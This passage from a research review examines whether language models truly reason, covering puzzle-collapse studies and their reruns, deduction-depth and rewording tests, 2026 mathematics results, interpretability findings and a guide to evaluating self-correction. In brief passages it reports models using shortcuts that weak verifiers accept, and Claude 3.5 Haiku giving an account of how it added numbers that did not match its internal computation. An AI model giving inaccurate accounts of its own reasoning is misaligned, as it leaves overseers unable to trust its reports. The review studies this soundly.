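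Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the method, but it is weak evidence that they could work it out, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise with solutions all over the web. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves, which a program would do for them.

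### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that the model did not have to produce long outputs. The model still had difficulty at around 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found no truncated answers in its Hanoi tests and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

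The results for River Crossing were very different, and the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a three-person boat. A four-person boat lets one actor-agent pair ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same pattern, whereas the solver has to search for one of very few safe sequences when the boat holds only three.

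Newer models can solve some harder puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time overall and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, and both solved River Crossing at levels where older models failed. But the improvement was uneven. GPT-5 Pro did best on logical satisfiability problems but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level, which Gemini 3 Pro passed.

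Utsho and colleagues argue that real algorithmic reasoning would fail gradually as puzzles grow, so an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But their paper also notes that its formula pⁿ produces a sharp collapse, so the shape of the accuracy curve can't distinguish algorithmic reasoning from pattern matching.

It is better to supply the method and look at where the errors occur. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, put the best strategy for each puzzle in the prompt and had the model make one move per call, with no memory of earlier calls. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and spread evenly over the moves, so voting among repeated calls can remove nearly all of them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this approach to complete the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves.

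In Checkers Jumping, the errors clustered on a few positions where the model was wrong more than half the time, so voting just confirmed the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé then added look-ahead. When the votes disagreed, the model predicted the next eight moves instead of one, and later votes drew on those predictions. These are the success rates for GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Voting on single moves | With look-ahead |
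|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

Success does not fall steadily down the third column, as it would if length were the main problem. The difficult positions also differed from model to model, so they are probably not inherently difficult. Look-ahead may help because a bad move often leads to an obvious contradiction a few moves later.

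These systems solve long puzzles partly because ordinary software keeps track of the state and combines the votes. A model working alone has to read its own earlier text, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models without long reasoning made more errors once their context contained earlier mistakes, and that removing the history reduced the effect. It also found that chain of thought greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one turn.

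Much of the collapse came from unreliable execution, which varies with the model, the puzzle and how the task is divided. The reruns undermine both the claim that output limits alone caused the collapse and the claim that it revealed a fixed limit on reasoning.

### Long deductions

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested newer models on logical deduction. Each problem is a small program of facts and rules, such as "p holds of X and Y if q holds of Y and X, and s holds of X". The model must say whether a given statement follows. To do this, it has to trace every rule back through further rules until it reaches facts, and the depth is the number of rules on the longest path. For each program, one statement is provable and another fails because of a single altered fact, so guessing scores 50%.

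All eight models were nearly perfect at shallow depths, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

The programs also get longer with depth, from 133 tokens to about 62,000 at depth 22. To separate the effects of depth and length, the researchers asked four open models questions of different depths about programs of the same length.

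| Depth | Accuracy, program grows with depth | Program length in tokens | Accuracy, program fixed at about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the model only has to find one fact, but its score still drops 14 points when the program is longer. Going from depth 0 to depth 10 in a program of fixed length lowers the score by another 17 points, so long context and deep reasoning are both hard for the model.

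As problems got deeper, most of the models increasingly answered "not provable" whether or not the statement was provable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that answer for 97 of the 100 provable statements. The same habit made it right about 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, but it identified the altered fact in only 11% of those cases. GPT-5.5 was right about 84 unprovable statements. It named the altered fact for 34 of them and blamed something provable for another 21, and the other 29 explanations were missing or too vague to assess. A test with only unprovable statements would have made both models look accurate.

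Depth is sometimes less of an obstacle. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could work out which items belong together from a long list of pairwise links. Reasoning models had error rates below 1%, which rose slowly as the chains got longer, while models without long reasoning got much worse. Training objectives may also affect how well models handle depth. In the RLCausal experiments, the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation was largest on problems with several steps. But none of the studies of commercial models can show that a training objective caused their results, because the models differ in many other ways.

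### Changing the surface of a problem

Rewording tests check whether a model depends on having seen a problem before. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model that had memorised the answer to the original would get the new versions wrong. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

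They also added clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In the baker problem, such a clause might be "five of the rolls were slightly burnt", which could lead a model to subtract another five. One such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined the results for new names and numbers, but not those for irrelevant clauses. They retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. One reason is that accuracy on the original questions was measured on only 100 questions, so the score of a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The 50 versions of each question also share a template, so they don't count as 50 independent tests.

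Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, so some of the lost accuracy was due to harder arithmetic rather than memorisation. For five of the eight models, the loss of accuracy was no longer significant with any of four other ways of writing the worked examples in the prompt.

This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't show that the models were robust. A test with 100 questions can easily miss a real drop of a few points. Mirzadeh and colleagues also saw accuracy fall across many models, a pattern that is missed when each model is tested separately. However, every model answered the same original questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised all their original scores.

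Irrelevant information reduces newer models' accuracy much less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 questions in several ways. Only the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added irrelevant context, and the stronger models mostly handled changes of wording and format. *BrainBench* (2026) found a similar difference on trick questions full of irrelevant detail, where GPT-4o mini scored 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93%. The 65% drop therefore poorly describes how current models perform on school mathematics.

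Models still have weaknesses on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) alters competition problems by renaming variables, changing the setting, adding plausible distractions or making changes that experts design to mislead a model without altering the answer. It reports examples in which frontier models lose accuracy, but because these were chosen to show failures, they can't be used to estimate how common failures are.

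Some newer tests are less strict about memorisation than GSM-Symbolic. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new versions of each question on every run, which prevents a model from learning the test set. But it keeps the final answer the same, so a model could still score by recalling the answer to the original question. Changing the numbers prevents this, but the scores are comparable only if the new arithmetic is no harder.

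### What the mathematics of 2026 rules out

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) recounts in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

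These results show that models can do more than repeat known solutions, because the open problems had none. The arguments in the machine-checked proofs are also valid, since a proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before it. FrontierMath scores are weaker evidence of valid reasoning because they depend on final answers.

The successes on open problems are compatible with the puzzle failures because an open problem needs to be solved only once. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Tower of Hanoi tests measure how often a model can follow a known procedure without a mistake, so an occasional success does little to improve the result.

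The proofs also do not show how the model found them or which training objective was responsible. Pretraining gave the model its mathematical knowledge, but reinforcement learning, imitation of worked solutions and heavy computation at test time could all have contributed. To separate their effects, someone would have to train comparable models with and without each one, and the leading companies treat the details of their methods as trade secrets.

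Researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine in July 2026 drew opposite conclusions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company's model reasons as a person would, and that it solved the unit distance problem without help from a proof checker. His claim about how the model reasons is hard to check because OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of its reasoning on that problem. Bubeck also called the Apple results "wrong", blamed them on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. GPT-5.5 still struggles at great depth in the deduction tests, but those tests used a different task, so they don't show whether it would fail the original puzzles.

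Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that the new results are remarkable but doubts that the models usually learn general algorithms. Kambhampati's hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together patterns from its training data and the reasoning text makes useful patterns easier to produce. On this view, the Apple puzzles exposed the limit of the patterns that training had supplied, and newer models have extended that limit. The hypothesis can explain a new proof built from familiar techniques, but that flexibility is also a weakness, because much human mathematics also combines familiar techniques. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it predicted which long or unfamiliar problems a given model would fail.

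Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agrees that reasoning models work better than their predecessors. But one of Mitchell's studies found them using "surface-level" shortcuts to solve visual analogy puzzles, and Mitchell argues that people can trust the models in research only if the models get the right answers for the right reasons. This matters most where no strong check exists. In the train experiments, for example, a weak verifier accepted shortcuts, which were much more common on the harder tasks.

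## What is found inside trained models

A correct proof doesn't show how a model found it, and the model's written reasoning may not either. Some researchers therefore study a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing an input. Activations can help show whether training produced a general procedure or a collection of narrow rules.

### Reading activations and changing them

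Probing tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers run many inputs through a trained model, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a variable from them. For the baker problem, the variable might be whether the baker ends up with fewer rolls. If the probe predicts the variable correctly on new problems, the activations contain that information.

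A model may represent a feature without using it. Retraining only the last layer can repair some image classifiers because their earlier layers represent features that have little effect on the output. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that when a probe could read several different variables from the same activations, it can't show which one the model uses.

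Activation patching changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it to find the parts of a language model that do arithmetic:

1. They ran one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", through the model and saved its activations.
2. They ran a second problem, such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced the activation of one component with the saved one.
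3. They measured how the probabilities of the two answers, 38 and 158, had changed.

With r as the second problem's answer (158), r′ as the first problem's answer (38), and P and P\* as the probabilities before and after the replacement, the effect is

½ · [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

If the replacement cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. If replacing a component changes neither probability, its effect is zero.

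Patching intervenes on the network, so unlike probing alone, it can provide evidence that the model uses an activation. Experiments that edit a chain of thought apply the same logic to written text.

Patching can still give misleading results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a copied activation may not fit the rest of the computation, and so may put the network in a state it would never normally reach. A component may also seem unimportant because another one does the same job.

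### Addition on a circle

The clearest example of a general procedure comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network learned to treat numbers as angles. If each unit is 1/113 of a full turn, or about 3.19°, then 100 is at 318.6° and 20 is at 63.7°. Together they make 382.3°, which is 22.3° past a full turn, the position of 7. The network adds the angles using sines and cosines, and its score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

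cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which correspond to going round the circle at different speeds. The five terms all reach their maximum when c is the right answer, and they tend to cancel out for wrong answers.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the error considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

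The network soon memorised every training pair but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data. The circular procedure formed gradually over most of that time, but accuracy on new pairs jumped only when the network lost its memorised answers.

Both methods fit the training pairs, so the error on those pairs did little to favour the general one. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters during training, favoured the general, circular procedure because that procedure needs smaller parameters. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never learned to generalise in this experiment. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings also led networks to learn different mechanisms for the same task.

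### Working out which quantities matter before writing

Ye and colleagues found signs of a general procedure in a small language model, using the same kind of generated word problems as in their work on mistakes and repairs. The harder set had at least 90 trillion solution templates, far too many for the model to memorise. Training solutions included only the steps needed for the answer. The model learned to write solutions that almost never contained an unnecessary step, which required some way to tell which quantities mattered.

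The researchers probed the model after it had read the question but before it wrote anything. On one set of problems, the probe identified whether a quantity was necessary for the answer with 99.8% accuracy for 15-step problems and 94.7% for 23-step problems, which were longer than any in training. The same method was much less accurate on a network with random parameters, so the probe was not just working out the answer itself. When the question came last, the model represented which quantities depended on which before it reached the question, including many quantities the answer did not require.

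The probe's errors also often matched the model's. On a test designed to make the model write unnecessary steps, the probe had wrongly marked between about half and five-sixths of the quantities in those steps as necessary. This overlap makes it more likely that the model uses the information, but is still a correlation. A direct test would change the activations that mark a quantity as necessary and check whether the model then included it in the solution.

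### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Larger models trained on ordinary text appear to do arithmetic less neatly. Nikankin and colleagues studied four of them, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, on short problems with two numbers. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to produce most of the model's correct arithmetic. (A neuron here is a single number within a layer's activations.)

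Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or fell within some range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, which makes it the highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic classifier matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

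They then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on other problems. It stayed above zero partly because other rules still supported the right answer. In snapshots from the training of another model, Pythia, the rules built up gradually from early on, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

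The researchers chose the types of rule by hand, so the classification partly reflects what people find easy to recognise. The models also read numbers up to at least several hundred as single tokens, which makes the digit-by-digit method taught in schools harder to learn.

Narrow rules can also combine into something close to a general procedure. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a method called circuit tracing to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a replacement model that imitates the original but uses features, which are patterns of activity that people can often interpret. They then graphed how the features influenced one another and the answer.

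The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. If the estimate is always within 4 of the true sum, this method is exact, even though each path uses narrow rules.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. The model wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

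The last-digit rule also worked outside plain sums. The same feature was active when the model predicted the publication year of a journal volume from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using the rule.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

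A model can also predict its training data almost perfectly without learning the law that generated it. Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where planets would go next had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain, and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

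This method tests how a model generalises from new examples, and it doesn't require reading the activations. But fine-tuning also changes the model, so poor force predictions don't prove that the original model contained nothing like force.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. A probe of the trained model's token representations recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise to calculate distances reliably.

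Liu and colleagues trained new models on a simplified version of the task, representing coordinates as ordinary numbers. The objective was to minimise the squared error in predicting the next position, and they added random noise to the earlier positions. They varied how many earlier positions the model could see, and probed it for force and for the dimensions of the elliptical orbit.

| Earlier positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
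|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given only two positions has to compute the planet's acceleration, which depends on the force, while a model given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The models with more positions also predicted more accurately, so an objective based on prediction error alone favours the ellipse. Fitting an ellipse works for every orbit in the training data, but it would fail if a passing star disturbed the planet. The evidence for both methods comes from probes, and Liu and colleagues did not change the activations to test whether the models used these methods.

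### How much a circuit explains

A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task, but a circuit that researchers find may account for only part of what a model does. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of everything outside their circuit with averages. The circuit kept 96% of the original performance, but this figure measures the right answer's score relative to that of the highest-scoring answer, so a right answer that came a close second would count as almost a full success. The test also used only short problems that the model had already solved, and it did not examine how a model decides to subtract in the baker problem.

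Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that the components researchers find can also depend on how they measure the behaviour and how they intervene.

Even an incomplete circuit can show that a mechanism contributes to an answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used features for Texas as an intermediate step. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that this step affected the answer. But the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it, so finding one mechanism does not rule out others.

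The objection is weakest against the modular-addition result, because Nanda and colleagues removed nearly everything outside the proposed mechanism and could test every possible input. That would not be possible for a large language model.

### Comparing training objectives from the inside

Most of these studies examine models trained with a single objective. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares how well reinforcement learning and SFT preserve existing circuits, and notes that interpretability studies rarely compare objectives.

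*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT and reinforcement learning on two Qwen models, training one copy of each model with each method on the same mathematics data. It then uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several models with one shared set of features. SFT added many features specific to the new model and weakened many old ones, while reinforcement learning added few and mostly kept the original features.

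The researchers also looked for features that helped the reinforcement-learning models on other subjects. They took questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, and found 50 features in one model and 16 in the other that were consistently more active after training. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the model and subject. Amplifying them in the original models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

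These results are weaker than they look. The selected questions were all ones that the trained model had answered correctly and the original wrongly, so any disruption could only lower the trained model's score and any change could only raise the original's. On multiple-choice questions, a changed answer will sometimes be right by luck. The main results also don't include the obvious control, the same intervention on randomly chosen features.

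Later work suggests that the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning depends on the training data. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a student model writes solutions and a teacher model scores every token. The method added no features to the student, and over 98% of the frequently used features changed in frequency by at most 20%. A preliminary round of SFT on the teacher's solutions also added no features. The SFT in Shi and colleagues' experiment did add features, but it used solutions from a separate, stronger model.

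The preliminary SFT changed how often the student used its existing features. Imposing the same changes on a student that had skipped the SFT, without altering its parameters, brought its accuracy close to that of the student that had received it. Applying the changes to shuffled features did not have this effect.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) used patching to exchange just eight dimensions of the activations between a model trained with reinforcement learning and its original version. Giving the trained model the original's values removed much of its gain in accuracy, and the reverse exchange gave much of that gain to the original. Exchanging random sets of eight dimensions had far smaller effects. The original must therefore have already contained most of the mechanisms it needed, which fits Yue and colleagues' conclusion that RLVR mainly makes better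 use of existing abilities. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) likewise lists several studies in which further training reused or strengthened mechanisms from pretraining.

These comparisons measure how much training changes a model's features and whether those changes improve its accuracy, but not whether the strengthened features represent the facts that determine an answer or a shortcut that happens to work on the test questions.

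## How to test a claim that a model has learned causal structure or self-correction

Suppose a team adds a new term to the reward in RLVR and calls the result "objective N". It uses this objective to train a 7-billion-parameter model on school word problems. The model gets 65% of new problems right, compared with 60% for a model trained with ordinary RLVR. The team claims that objective N makes a model learn causal structure and correct itself. The five-point gain is consistent with this claim, but it could also come from better arithmetic, a stronger habit of subtracting whenever a problem says "left", more computation, or luck. To support the claim, a study would have to rule out each of these explanations.

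### Deciding what to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark articles defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured that ability. In a worked example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning.

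They recommend splitting a broad ability into parts and measuring each one separately. The claim about objective N has at least three:

- The model works from the facts that determine an answer and ignores features that merely accompany it.
- It correctly predicts what happens when someone sets a variable.
- It repairs its own wrong answers, without outside information, more often than it spoils right ones.

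*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from the social sciences. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). If objective N raises scores on long multiplication as much as on questions about interventions, better calculation is a simpler explanation than learned causal structure. The UniCo results had this problem, since scores rose about as much on questions that needed no causal reasoning as on those that did.

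### Changing only the objective

The team needs two models that start from the same base model and train on the same problems with the same amount of computation. Helff and colleagues' experiment with train rules is a good example, because only the verifier differed between their two models. If the new term requires a second model to score each attempt, ordinary RLVR should get enough extra training to match that added computation. The team should also try the same number of settings for each objective, since careful tuning of the baseline removed much of the apparent progress in the work that followed invariant risk minimisation.

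A third model would train with a scrambled version of the new term, which gives the same bonuses to randomly chosen attempts. If this model gains as much as the one trained with the real term, it did not matter which attempts got the bonuses. This control is worth running because random rewards once raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21 points.

Before training starts, the team should write down the distribution shifts it will test, the main measure and the size of gain that would count as success. Otherwise it could try twenty shifts and report the three on which objective N did best. Another group should plant at least one shortcut in the training data without telling the people who design the objective.

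### Excluding the rivals to causal learning

To test whether a model has memorised the wording of familiar problems, the team changes the names, objects and phrasing of each one. As in counterfactual data augmentation, some edits should keep the answer and others should change it. If every edit kept the answer, a model that ignored the edited words would pass. Any new numbers should be no harder to work with than the old ones, and no other program must remove the names before the model reads the problem. Isomorphic perturbation testing similarly renames the objects that a model's answer refers to.

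Renaming would not catch the habit of subtracting at the word "left". For that, the team has to break the correlation. Suppose "left" points to the right operation in 90% of the training problems. The team builds three test sets in which it does so 90%, 50% and 10% of the time:

| "Left" points to the right operation | Model that follows the word | Model that uses the quantities | Model that follows the word on 30% of problems |
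|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 73% |

In the last column, accuracy falls by 24 points while the correlation falls by 80. The ratio, 0.3, is the share of problems on which the model follows the word. Real models also make other mistakes, so the useful comparison is between the slopes for the two objectives. If objective N works, accuracy should fall less under it. CausalFlip offers another way to reverse a correlation, using pairs of similar questions with opposite answers.

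A model may answer questions about interventions correctly because it has read the answers. The team can rule this out by inventing causal systems with meaningless names and testing interventions that were absent from training. The hospital example would work if invented words replaced "resistance", "drug" and "survival". The survival rate is 0.74 among patients observed to take the drug and 0.25 if everyone has to take it, so a model that answered 0.74 when asked about the second case would have ignored the difference. Questions for which the two figures are the same cannot reveal this mistake. To check discriminant validity, the test also needs association questions that require equally long calculations.

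To test whether the model can also discover causes, the team would have to leave the causal arrows out of the problems and let the model choose experiments to work them out.

A probe might find a variable inside the model that tracks whether the baker ends up with fewer rolls. This shows only a correlation, but activation patching can test whether the model uses the variable. The team runs "sold 19" and "bought 19" versions of the problem, then copies the variable's value from the second run into the first. If the model uses the variable, the answer should change from 29 to 67. Any other change might mean that the patch disrupted the network, so the team should also patch random directions of the same size. Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer requires a separate method, such as the measure of causal importance, which cuts the reasoning short.

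### Testing self-correction

To test self-correction, researchers should use errors that each trained model makes itself, because inserted mistakes may be unusually easy to notice. They should ask the model to review every answer, right or wrong, using the same wording each time. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tried five wordings with 11 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and more forceful requests to switch answers made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

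In a test of self-correction, the model's first answer also has to be its best effort. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this a condition for any claim that a model can improve on its own answers. Huang and colleagues showed why with a task in which a model writes text that must meet certain requirements. An earlier study had reported that self-correction raised the score on this task from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more fully in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

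The results should show changes in both directions. Zhang relates them to the change in accuracy as follows:

change = (1 − first accuracy) × repair rate − first accuracy × damage rate

The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. Suppose the model trained with objective N gets 60 of 100 problems right at first, then repairs 12 wrong answers and spoils 9 right ones. Its repair rate is 12/40 = 30% and its damage rate is 9/60 = 15%, for a net gain of 3 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 80% would lose 6 points. The rates are therefore a better measure of the revision than the net change, which also depends on initial accuracy.

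In real results, repairs and new errors can nearly cancel out. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers to a set of expert-level questions from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. A large net gain can also hide new errors. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K in Zhang's study, although revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. Counting repairs and new errors separately can also show where an improvement comes from. *BiVerify* (2026) compares its method for checking mathematical answers with a version that checks in only one direction. Over 1,190 cases, the full method repaired 261 answers and the simpler version 210, while each made 22 right answers wrong.

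The team should also record whether the model revised any answers. In Zhang's study, OLMo-3-7B got 533 GSM8K problems right both before and after review, because the procedure kept the original answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* reports that its smallest model, when prompted with Reflexion, judged all its answers correct and never tried again.

Finally, the team should test both parts of the claim together on problems where the word "left" suggests the wrong operation, because a model can use the same shortcuts when it checks its work.

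### Matching the computation

Suppose a first answer takes 1,000 tokens, and a review and rewrite take another 2,000. The same budget would pay for three separate answers and a majority vote:

| Procedure | Right out of 100 | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 60 | 1,000 |
| Revise every answer | 63 | 3,000 |
| Most common of three fresh answers | 66 | 3,000 |
| Revise only the wrong answers | 72 | 1,800 |

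The last row looks best, but it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Among the procedures that could work in practice, voting gains 6 points and revision gains 3. The model repairs some of its errors, but voting is a better use of the tokens. Kamoi and colleagues treat whether a model can correct its errors and whether revision beats other methods as separate research questions, and a study needs a strong baseline such as voting only if it claims that revision beats other methods.

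*Sample More, Reflect Less* offers a practical way to compare methods at equal token use. The model writes 16 independent answers to each problem, and a program repeatedly draws smaller groups from them and takes a vote within each group. This gives a curve of voting accuracy against tokens, so each method can be compared with voting at the number of tokens that method used, including those for critiques. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than voting. In ten, the method was reliably worse, although only two of those results held after correcting for the number of comparisons. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and much larger ones could behave differently.

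*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) also found that voting was highly competitive with Reflexion and with debate between copies of a model when budgets were matched. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 matched comparisons. Its advantage was greatest when budgets were tight, because debating models use tokens to read one another's answers.

Some recent papers still lack this control. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models write eight solutions, revise each one over four rounds, and then vote. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.0% on MATH-500 this way, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. But each round takes three model calls per solution, so the method uses 104 calls per problem and the baseline uses 8. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched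 the number of solutions and not the total computation. The gain is large enough that it might remain if the baseline vote used similar computation, but someone would have to run that comparison to find out.

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, adding votes makes the wrong answer almost certain to win. A model that gives the wrong answer, 29, to the reworded baker problem 60% of the time and the right answer, 67, the other 40% would do worse with more votes. Revision could help on such problems, so the team should report them separately. Voting on every problem can also waste computation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, found that small models could do better with 23–30% of the computation if they voted only when it helped. This result assumes perfect knowledge of when to vote, so it is an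 upper bound on the benefit.

### How many problems and training runs

Only 16% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of problems a comparison needs. In simplified form it is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and V is the variance across problems of the difference between the two models' scores. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

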